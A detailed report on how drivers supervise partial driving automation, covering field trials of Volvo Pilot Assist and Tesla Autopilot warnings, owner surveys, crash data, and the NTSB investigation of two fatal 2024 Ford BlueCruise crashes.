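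The trial ran from November 2016 to May 2019, and Volvo dealers updated the software twice during it. The first update kept the steering on in places where it used to drop out, such as past exits without lane lines. The second made the hands-on-wheel reminders more urgent, with escalating tones and an icon that turned from amber to red. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. In the results below, "distracted" means doing something that takes both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The figures cover driving above 25 mph on highways and other limited-access roads.

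| Group | Half of the month | Hours driven with Pilot Assist | Time distracted, manual driving | Time distracted, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| A | Second | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | First | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| B | Second | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | First | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| C | Second | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning, roughly twice its rate in manual driving. Reagan and colleagues think that drivers in the first two groups stopped watching as they came to trust the system. They suggest that group C, who drove much more on the highways where Pilot Assist works best, may have adapted almost at once.

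Some of these figures are based on little driving, as the hours column shows. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use across ten people. They were distracted for about nine of those minutes, nearly all of it spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks, so one or two people eating breakfast on the way to work could have produced the figure. Group A's increase over the month was not statistically significant on this measure.

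IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reported that all three groups in the trial were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, that was true only in the second half. Over the whole month, weighting the table's percentages by hours gives about 11% of group A's time distracted with Pilot Assist and about 14% when driving manually. For group B, the figures are about 11% and 12%.

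Group C supplied 26 of the roughly 31 hours of Pilot Assist driving, so its high rate of distraction is harder to dismiss as chance. The cause is less clear because several things changed at once. Group C had the newest software, and the researchers now recruited only people who drove at least 100 miles on highways each week. Groups A and B had been told mainly about the system's limits, while group C was told about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Any of these changes could have made people more relaxed about looking away.

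Some of the distraction was also fairly mild. Group C's drivers often just held a phone, and they spent less than 1% of their Pilot Assist time manipulating one, which is more dangerous. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were distracted about as much as in manual driving. This suggests the automated steering made the difference, probably because drivers who still have to steer also have to watch the road.

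### How Tesla drivers learned the timing of the warnings

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how drivers respond to a car's repeated warnings to pay attention, whereas the Volvo trial measured what drivers did instead of watching the road. The researchers lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each person had an hour and a half of training and then kept the car for a month. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, before the Autopilot recall. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles.

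The first warning was silent and appeared on the central screen as a small icon of hands on a wheel, a message asking for a slight turning force, and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the car escalated to tones and then a slowdown, much as earlier versions had, and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could stop the sequence by nudging the steering wheel or rolling one of the small scroll wheels on it.

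| Week | Silent warnings per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Silent warnings rose by 26% over the month, while escalated ones fell by 64%. The drivers seem to have learned that the silent warning had no penalty but that they could lose Autopilot at the later stages, and to have used the silent warning as a cue for when to respond. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the warnings in week 1 but only 43% in week 4. When a warning ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner than they had at first. Just before, during and after the silent warnings, the share of time they spent on things unrelated to driving rose by nine percentage points.

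The warnings made the longest lapses rarer. Lockouts also fell, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects that driver's learning. It is hard to say whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones. A longer lapse raises the odds of a crash, but IIHS points out that lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

The trial also gives some measure of how often the hands-on-wheel test is wrong. In about half of the silent warnings that analysts could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough to register. Drivers also satisfied the sensor 126 times with a knee or some other part of the body. The silent warnings drew drivers' eyes away from the road to the screen that displayed them. Drivers looked at the road for an estimated 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a silent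 warning, but only 56% while it was showing.

Around the silent warnings, the time these drivers spent looking at the road may hardly have changed between week 1 and week 4. The share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulders rose by nine percentage points, but the share they spent looking at the central screen fell by eight. The team studied only the warnings and the ten seconds on either side, and did not compare these periods with manual driving. For about a third of the silent warnings, they could not code where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The finding that drivers learned the timing of the warnings is well supported, but the study does not show how attentive they were during the rest of the trip.

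### Trials that found less distraction

Two other field studies are more reassuring. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent ten cars to 120 drivers in turn, for four weeks each, in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute conducted for NHTSA. The drivers covered 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automated, almost six times the distance in the Tesla trial. They did other things at the wheel, but this was not related to whether the automation was on. The team also found no statistical relationship between automation and the rate of crashes and near-crashes. However, there were only 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, so the team could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

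The second study has the better design. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, gave 30 commuters one of five car models for six to eight weeks and told them to leave the automation off one day a week. This matters because drivers in the other trials chose when to switch it on. A driver who wants to eat may turn on Pilot Assist first, so the automation would not be the cause of the eating. People also tend to use automation on easy stretches of road, where they might look away more anyway. The day without automation gives a comparison on the same commute, but an imperfect one, because drivers still chose when to use automation on the other days.

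Cooper and colleagues found that neither signs of fatigue nor fidgeting, which they treated as a sign of boredom, rose significantly compared with that control day. They also concluded that drivers' patterns of texting and radio use challenge the assumption that automation leads to dangerous distraction. Drivers switched to manual control when driving became demanding. But as in the Tesla trial, system warnings became more frequent the longer people used the cars.

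*A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior*, a companion experiment from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (the research charity of the American motoring association AAA), measured drivers' workload directly. At first, drivers seemed to pay more attention to driving with automation than without it. After six to eight weeks of practice, they paid less attention while using it than they had at first, at least on undemanding roads. This resembles the pattern in groups A and B and suggests that a trial lasting a few days would overstate how attentive drivers remain.

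A month in a borrowed car may also be too short for drivers to get used to partial automation. AAA Foundation (2020) summarized two sets of recordings. In one, people driving their own cars were more likely to do other tasks while using adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together. In the other, drivers showed signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of the periods with both features on and 3.4% of those with both off. Crashes and near-crashes that might have involved drowsiness were too few to support any conclusion.

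The AAA Foundation has since begun a study that could settle several of these questions. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to use recordings of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, in cars with newer systems. The study will examine whether people turn the system on because they are about to do something distracting or are getting sleepy. The June 2025 announcement included no results.

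### What owners believe about their cars

People who chose and paid for a system may treat it differently from volunteers. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users, split almost evenly among General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

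These answers concern overreliance, which a camera trial cannot detect. Super Cruise had the highest figure even though it was designed to watch the driver's eyes, so better monitoring does not by itself correct what people believe. Super Cruise also allows hands-free driving, and General Motors advertised it with drivers clapping along to a song. IIHS suspected that the design and marketing both contributed. The owners also differed, including in age. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. The journal version, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, warns that the results may not generalize from one group of owners to another.

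About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and would not turn back on. Some of them were confusing a brief suspension with a lockout, but the figure is believable because 4 of the 14 drivers in the Tesla trial locked themselves out within a month. Most owners who had received attention reminders found them helpful, though some also found them annoying.

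NHTSA had criticized Autopilot for switching off its steering when the driver steered. A second survey, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), examined whether this design affects how willing drivers are to step in. It grouped 1,260 owners by how their system responds to steering. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep helping while the driver moves the car within its lane, whereas Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centering the car. Each group included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that does not, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

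The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car with its automation on. In one, the car came up behind a pickup in the next lane whose trailer was weaving in and out. Owners of shared-steering systems were 48% less likely than the other group to say they would keep driving hands-free, and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side. When the pickup held steady but rode on the lane line, the differences were 40% and 26%. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about driving hands-free.

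One explanation is that drivers learn to leave the wheel alone if they have to turn the system back on after every correction. The idea is plausible, but these are statements about what people would do, and owners of different brands may differ in ways unrelated to steering.

Most owners in the survey also believed their car kept helping after they steered, including many whose cars did not. This belief may help explain the crashes in which Tesla drivers accidentally switched off Autosteer, since drivers who think the car is still helping have little reason to check.

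### From looking away to crashing

In ordinary driving, looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). With partial automation, the car keeps steering and maintaining its distance while the driver looks away. Each glance away should therefore be less dangerous, but drivers may look away more often, which could cancel out the benefit. Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation or without it.

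Insurance claims can show results directly. IIHS (2024) brought together two sets of studies, the first by its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which collects claims from insurers covering 85% of US private passenger vehicles. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. For BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, the reduction was 13% with the same two features and 25% when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation again added no significant reduction.

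Claims data do not record what kind of road a crash happened on, so low-speed collisions could hide a benefit on highways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states to examine the same models, focusing on the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. The Nissan results initially looked very good. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. The reduction was 49% with automatic braking and forward collision warning alone, and 54% with adaptive cruise control added. Lane-departure crashes were 44% lower with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention.

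But the advantage was just as large on slower roads, where drivers seldom have much use for the system. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT Assist's lane centering works only when there is a vehicle ahead to follow. Something else about the cars or their buyers was probably responsible. The gap was widest after dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have decent headlights. Headlights can't explain the whole gap, since other IIHS research found that acceptable ones cut single-vehicle night crashes by only about 15% compared with poor ones. The people who paid for the better-equipped car may also have been more careful drivers. Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes for BMWs on any kind of road.

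IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The evidence supports the narrower claim that nobody has found a safety benefit in these two carmakers' older systems. The studies could easily have missed a benefit or a harm, because neither dataset records whether the system was on. In the Volvo trial, groups A and B used Pilot Assist for only 7% and 10% of their highway driving. If people used a system for 10% of the driving in which they might crash, halving crashes while it was on would cut their total by 5%, and doubling them would raise it by 10%. Either change would be hard to separate from the effects of differences in headlights and buyers.

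Police reports also undercount distraction. For the 2026 phone study, IIHS compared them with data from safe-driving apps. The app data showed that drivers used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but police recorded phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes. The app figures include drivers who had the screen unlocked for navigation, but the undercount was nearly as severe when those drivers were excluded.

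The newest field data come from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which assembled 16,446 recordings of 364 people taking over from driver-assistance systems in 99 car models. Excluding planned maneuvers, such as turns and stops at red lights, left 6,206 takeovers. Where drivers braked or steered, they did so before the system switched off 65.6% of the time, so in most of these cases they were evidently paying attention.

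The danger often kept growing after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, meaning how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average. Some of this is unavoidable, because a car keeps closing until the brakes have slowed it enough. A supervisor therefore needs time for the correction to work as well as time to notice the error.

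These drivers are not typical, since they used openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that people have to install themselves, or recorded their cars with it. The recordings also contain only takeovers, so they would not include errors that drivers never noticed.

IIHS has become a little more hopeful in public. In July 2026, Harkey told WTOP News that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he still worried that it would encourage distraction (*New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026). He gave no new crash figures for these systems.

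## Ford BlueCruise and two fatal crashes under a driver-facing camera

Ford introduced BlueCruise, its hands-free partial automation system, in 2021. It came with two safeguards of the kind the NTSB had asked Tesla and other carmakers to add after the Williston crash. Software limits hands-free driving to suitable highways, and a camera monitors where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph within eight days of each other, killing three people. The camera system classified the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before each crash.

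### How hands-free mode works

Hands-free mode works only in what Ford calls Blue Zones. These are limited-access highways that the car has detailed maps for and that meet Ford's limits on lane width and curvature. WardsAuto puts the network at 130,000 miles in North America. To start hands-free mode, the driver must be centered in a marked lane, look ahead and apply some force to the wheel. The driver can then let go, at speeds up to 80 mph. On most other roads with lane markings, BlueCruise offers only its hands-on mode, which works at up to 113 mph.

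The camera sits on top of the steering column, facing the driver. Its software estimates the direction of her gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the center screen, the instrument panel or a side window. Only looking at the front windshield counts as attentive. After five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, she gets a visual alert with a chime. If she is looking at the instrument panel, where the visual alert appears, the chime comes three seconds later. If she still does not look ahead, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning she can feel, then brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

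The driver's attention matters a great deal at highway speed because, above a certain speed, the car's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. The NTSB gives the threshold as 65 mph, and NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives it as 62 mph. Ford did this because, at long range, sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system but does not mention the threshold.

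Automatic emergency braking can still act above that speed, but only if the radar and camera together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. A Mach-E driver doing 75 mph at night was therefore, in practice, the only safeguard against hitting a stopped car, and she could not have learned this from the manual.

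### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the center screen to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane. The Mach-E hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, rolling it onto its roof and killing its driver.

The Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 grams per deciliter, nearly four times the Texas legal limit of 0.08. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped but thought his impairment might have been the reason. Police checked the Mach-E's driver at the scene and found no signs of intoxication.

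An attentive driver had a good chance of avoiding the Honda. The road was straight and lit, at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and the car would have been in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. The driver of a Chevrolet farther ahead had seen it and changed lanes. The Mach-E's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

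The camera system's data for the last five seconds contradict him. At 74.7 mph, a car covers about 110 feet every second.

| Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance covered | Distance left to the Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center screen | 1.4 seconds | 153 feet | 394 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet | 351 feet |
| Center screen | 1.6 seconds | 175 feet | 175 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet | 131 feet |
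| Center screen | 1.0 second | 110 feet | 22 feet |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet | 0 feet |

The driver spent about 438 of the last 548 feet looking at the screen. When his first glance at the road ended, he had 3.2 seconds left before impact. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked away only briefly took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard. If he had recognized the Honda during that first glance and braked hard 1.5 seconds later, he could have slowed to roughly 25 mph before impact. In another study the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. By the end of his second glance, he had 1.2 seconds left, less than the average response time in the simulator study.

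The 0.4 seconds was probably not long enough to recognize a stopped car. In laboratory tests, people can pick out an obvious hazard from road footage that brief when half the scenes contain one, but they miss 57% of the hazards when only 1% do. A driver on a nearly empty highway at night has little reason to expect a stationary car in his lane.

Ford's software gave no alert during these five seconds because each glance at the road lasted at least 0.2 seconds, which reset the timer to zero. Within the recorded period, the timer ran for 1.4, 1.6, and 1.0 seconds, well short of the five needed for an alert. Each look away from the road was also shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's design guidelines allow for a single glance at an in-car device. The system recorded the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every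 five seconds indefinitely without getting an alert.

He did get alerts for longer lapses, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each meant he had been looking away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. The alerts made him look up, but he then looked away again.

### Applying Euro NCAP's rule to the same drive

Euro NCAP, a European program that rates the safety of new cars, has criteria that address this pattern. For a top rating, a system must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time. It must also detect when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB took these criteria from a protocol dated October 2025, long after Ford had built the two cars.

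The board estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It added the 4 seconds in the glance record to the 5 to 8 seconds before each of the two alerts. By that estimate, he exceeded Euro NCAP's limit by 4 to 10 seconds.

The estimate is somewhat too high because most of the lapse that triggered the alert at 29 seconds happened before the last 30 seconds began. Counting only the one second inside that period gives 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the limit. But the limit applies to any 30-second period, and an earlier one better shows whether a warning could have come in time. In the 30 seconds before the second alert, both long lapses count in full and total 10 to 16 seconds. A system following Euro NCAP's rule would therefore have registered accumulated distraction by the time he was about 880 feet from the Honda, unless he had looked ahead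 for two full seconds between the lapses. The NTSB's report does not establish whether he did.

A warning at that moment would have added little, since Ford's alert was already sounding. Euro NCAP's reset rule would have mattered more, because glances of 0.4 seconds would not have cleared the count and the system would still have classed him as distracted when he went back to the screen. The three-second limit would also have triggered each alert two seconds earlier. Nobody can say whether he would have responded differently, since he had already gone back to the screen after two alerts.

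The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The board also used the term "complacency", which fits him better under this report's definitions because he had bought the car new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and seemed to understand the system's limits. There is strong evidence that he was distracted but weaker evidence that automation caused it, since people also look at navigation screens when steering by hand. However, a driver steering by hand would have found it harder to look at the screen for four seconds out of five without drifting out of the lane.

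### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

At 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in hands-free mode, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed two men, one standing beside the Elantra and the other getting out of it.

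This time the driver using BlueCruise was impaired. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, working back from a hospital test taken three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania's legal limit is 0.08. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but it was not possible to tell from the level how recently she had used it.

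Her speed left her less time to see the stopped cars. On the curve where they stood, a driver could see at least 524 feet ahead, a distance that takes about five seconds to cover at 71 mph and almost eight at 45. Another car had just swerved around the Elantra and might have blocked her view for part of that time. The board still concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to begin an evasive maneuver.

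The driver received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, the camera system recorded her gaze as continuously on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the only image it saved, from two seconds before the crash, shows her forearms on the wheel and her left hand holding what looks like a phone, a dark rectangular object with her thumb wrapped around it. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone to see whether she was using an app.

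### Why a look at a phone could pass for a look at the road

The camera system measures the direction of the driver's gaze but not the distance to what she is looking at. A phone held at the top of the steering wheel can lie in nearly the same direction as the road, so a look at either one falls in the windshield zone. The camera also cannot capture a phone held there, because it faces the driver from the steering column and its view does not include the space between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

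Investigators tested this explanation in November 2024 in a parked Mach-E, with Ford's help. They adjusted the seat and wheel to match the saved picture and asked a man to hold a phone where the driver had apparently held hers. Whenever he looked at the phone, either upright or sideways, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield".

The other trials suggest that the tracking itself was fairly accurate. When the man looked at a marker on top of the wheel with no phone in the way, the system correctly classed his gaze as on the instruments. It did the same for markers just below the windshield, except in one trial where a sideways phone forced him to move his head and the result flickered between two zones. The error came from the system treating everything in the direction of the windshield as the road.

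The test involved one person, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It showed that the driver could have used a phone without setting off an alert, but could not establish whether she did. Even if the system had recognized a phone, the two men might still have died, because alcohol can keep a driver from reacting to something directly in front of her. Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment.

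Euro NCAP's criteria cover this case too, since they require a system to detect a phone held high on the steering wheel. In one IIHS test, the driver holds a rectangular object that stands in for a phone.

### Speed, work zones and emergency braking

The NTSB also criticized what BlueCruise allowed drivers to do, especially with speed. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control limits the cruise speed using road signs and map data, but BlueCruise does not require it, and drivers who use it can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the speed limit.

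The board inferred that the feature was off in Philadelphia because the car was traveling about 27 mph over the limit. This assumes the car's camera detected the 45 mph signs. Ford's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, so if the camera missed the signs, the feature could have allowed 75 mph. The car did not record whether the feature was on or which limit it had detected. Even if the feature had been on and the camera had detected the signs correctly, the car could have gone 65 mph, which would have given the driver only about half a second more to see the Elantra than she had at 71 mph.

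A lower speed limit in a work zone did not restrict hands-free mode either. Closed or narrowed lanes usually do restrict it, but the lanes in Philadelphia were 11 feet wide, still wide enough to meet Ford's requirements. The NTSB suggested that the system should allow less speeding in work zones.

It also objected that drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. Both drivers had left emergency braking on, and it prevented neither crash. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system first detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence rating of zero on a five-point scale. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

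Better emergency braking might have helped more than better supervision, since it does not depend on the driver's condition. From September 2029, a NHTSA standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, they must brake, but the standard does not specify by how much. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that began emergency braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. At 45 mph, the limit in the Philadelphia work zone, a car that met the standard would have stopped in time.

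The board praised Ford for restricting hands-free mode to mapped highways, monitoring drivers through both gaze and steering torque, and letting drivers make small steering corrections without switching BlueCruise off. IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated the system favorably against its competitors. Both crashes happened on highways where Ford allowed hands-free driving, so the road restriction worked as intended, but cars can break down on those highways too.

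### Crashes that the maker does not hear about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. The NTSB had found out only because a state police officer called to ask whether the agency had experience with BlueCruise.

These delays weaken NHTSA's main source of information about such crashes. Under its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash met certain criteria. These include a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or the involvement of someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The deadline is counted from the day the company learns of the crash, and the order does not require companies to have a way of learning about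 crashes.

The resulting counts reflect differences in data collection more than differences in safety. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. Tesla identified 83% of its cases from data its cars sent wirelessly. Ford also collects data wirelessly, but its programs did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. Tesla's share of the technology is far too small to explain its share of the reports, since 54% of 2023 models from nine other carmakers, which sell most of the cars on US roads, could center themselves in a lane. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

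The cars' recordings were also incomplete. No US rule requires a car to record whether partial automation was on. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored images of the road and the system's detection of the Honda recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, although police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. In Philadelphia, the same type of module stored only two seconds of data before impact, so investigators could not tell when the other car had swerved out of the way. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from the camera system's supplier to read either car's data. The board said that without that help, neither it nor the police could have determined that BlueCruise was on.

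The five seconds of driver-glance data from the San Antonio crash exist because Ford chose to record them. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add a requirement to record automation data. The agency had planned to consider automation data separately but dropped that plan in 2025.

### What the NTSB recommended and how Ford replied

When the NTSB announced its findings on March 31, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB, 2026). Two weeks later, the agency sent letters with six new recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026).

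The letter to Ford asks for driver monitoring that adds up short distractions, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also asks Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to allow less speeding. Both requests apply only to new vehicles, so cars already on the road would not change.

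The board asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. In 2020 it had wanted NHTSA and SAE to develop standards together, but NHTSA reported that SAE showed little interest, so the board now wants NHTSA to act alone. It also asked NHTSA to require that cars record how their automation was operating and notify the manufacturer of a reportable crash. In its sixth recommendation, the board asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds.

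The NTSB repeated its 2022 recommendation that new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit impaired driving, which may be the recommendation most relevant to the Philadelphia crash. Congress had ordered NHTSA to issue a rule on such technology by November 2024, but the agency missed the deadline.

Ford told WardsAuto that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The company called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to give the recommendations serious consideration. The statement about defects is compatible with the findings of the NTSB, which faulted Ford's design choices and did not report that any part had broken. The statement about alcohol is misleading for San Antonio, where the intoxicated man was in the car that Ford's customer hit. A sober driver whose car had broken down in the same lane would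 have been in the same danger.

Ford also told The Wall Street Journal, for *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, that its automation is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and that it has covered more than half a billion miles. The mileage is hard to interpret without the crash rate for manual driving on the same highways and a complete count of BlueCruise crashes, which Ford probably doesn't have. The safety claim also leaves out the main risk, which is that drivers stop paying attention.

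Ford had evidence of that risk before the launch. According to internal documents from 2018 and 2019 that The Wall Street Journal reviewed, some test drivers misunderstood the features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings to take over. *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* (Jacobs) reports that 80% of participants in one early trial missed critical cues when the system switched off, though that trial used General Motors' Super Cruise as a benchmark, so the figure does not describe BlueCruise. Ford says it improved the dashboard graphics and alerts before the launch and has found no sign of confusion among customers since. Clearer graphics could help a driver who does not know which mode is on, but the San Antonio driver kept looking at a different screen.

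### NHTSA's investigation

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2021 to 2024 Mach-Es with BlueCruise. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2024), Ford's two reports under the Standing General Order prompted the evaluation. Ford filed them only after a forum post and a police officer's phone call had alerted it to the crashes.

In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 129,222 cars. By then, it had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that didn't involve a crash, across BlueCruise and Ford's simpler hands-on system. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four frontal collisions with something stopped or moving slowly in the lane, two of them in Mach-Es with BlueCruise. Many of the other reports described cruise control unexpectedly failing to slow for a vehicle ahead, until the driver braked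 hard or emergency braking activated.

NHTSA said it would study both BlueCruise's limits and drivers' ability to respond when a situation exceeds them. Its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), a letter sent to Ford that June, asks how well customers' understanding of BlueCruise matches what it can do. It also asks which forms of misuse Ford considered during development, how the system behaves in work zones, and how many miles people have driven with it on. With the mileage, NHTSA could begin to estimate a crash rate, which it could not do for Autopilot.

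NHTSA was still investigating when The Wall Street Journal published its report, and WardsAuto mentioned no outcome in its coverage of the NTSB's findings in spring 2026. If NHTSA finds a defect, it can seek a recall of the Mach-Es already on the road, which the NTSB's recommendations to Ford do not cover.

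## Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and the task of watching a system that seldom fails

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more ambitious product than Autopilot, drives on city streets as well as highways, stopping for traffic lights and turning at junctions. Ford, by contrast, allows hands-free driving only on highways it has mapped. Tesla's system is still Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. According to Tesla, cars with the system on travel about six million miles between major collisions. Even if the true figure is much lower, most drivers will use the system for years without a major collision, which makes it hard for them to believe they still need to watch.

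### From the 2020 beta to version 15

Tesla released the first beta of Full Self-Driving to customers in 2020. According to *Article 39*, a safety case the company wrote for European regulators, the software now changes lanes, joins and leaves highways, obeys traffic signals, goes around roundabouts, turns at intersections, and makes room for pedestrians and cyclists. It uses eight cameras and no radar. Version 15 began reaching US customers on November 21, 2026.

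Tesla still says that the driver must monitor the surroundings, supervise the system and be ready to intervene at all times, but the job has grown with the software. A driver supervising Autopilot on a highway mostly watches the lane and the vehicle ahead. On a city street, she also has to check that the car has identified the signal correctly, picked the right lane and detected the person stepping off the curb, and guess what the car will do next.

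In January 2022, a Twitter user wrote that the Full Self-Driving beta had not led to a single accident or injury, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Correct." By then, according to The Columbian, dozens of drivers had complained to NHTSA about the beta, and at least eight of the complaints involved crashes. In February 2023, Tesla said it would recall 362,000 cars to update the software after NHTSA found that the software did not follow traffic laws closely enough, PBS News reported.

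Since then, Tesla has made its cars better at detecting inattention and has also allowed more of it. Detection improved most in 2024, when a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes became the main check, according to Digital Trends (2026). Tesla acknowledges in its manual that the camera does not work in some conditions, such as poor light. Updates in 2026 let it work in more conditions. If drivers ignore a series of escalating warnings, the car alerts them to take over immediately and then slows to a stop.

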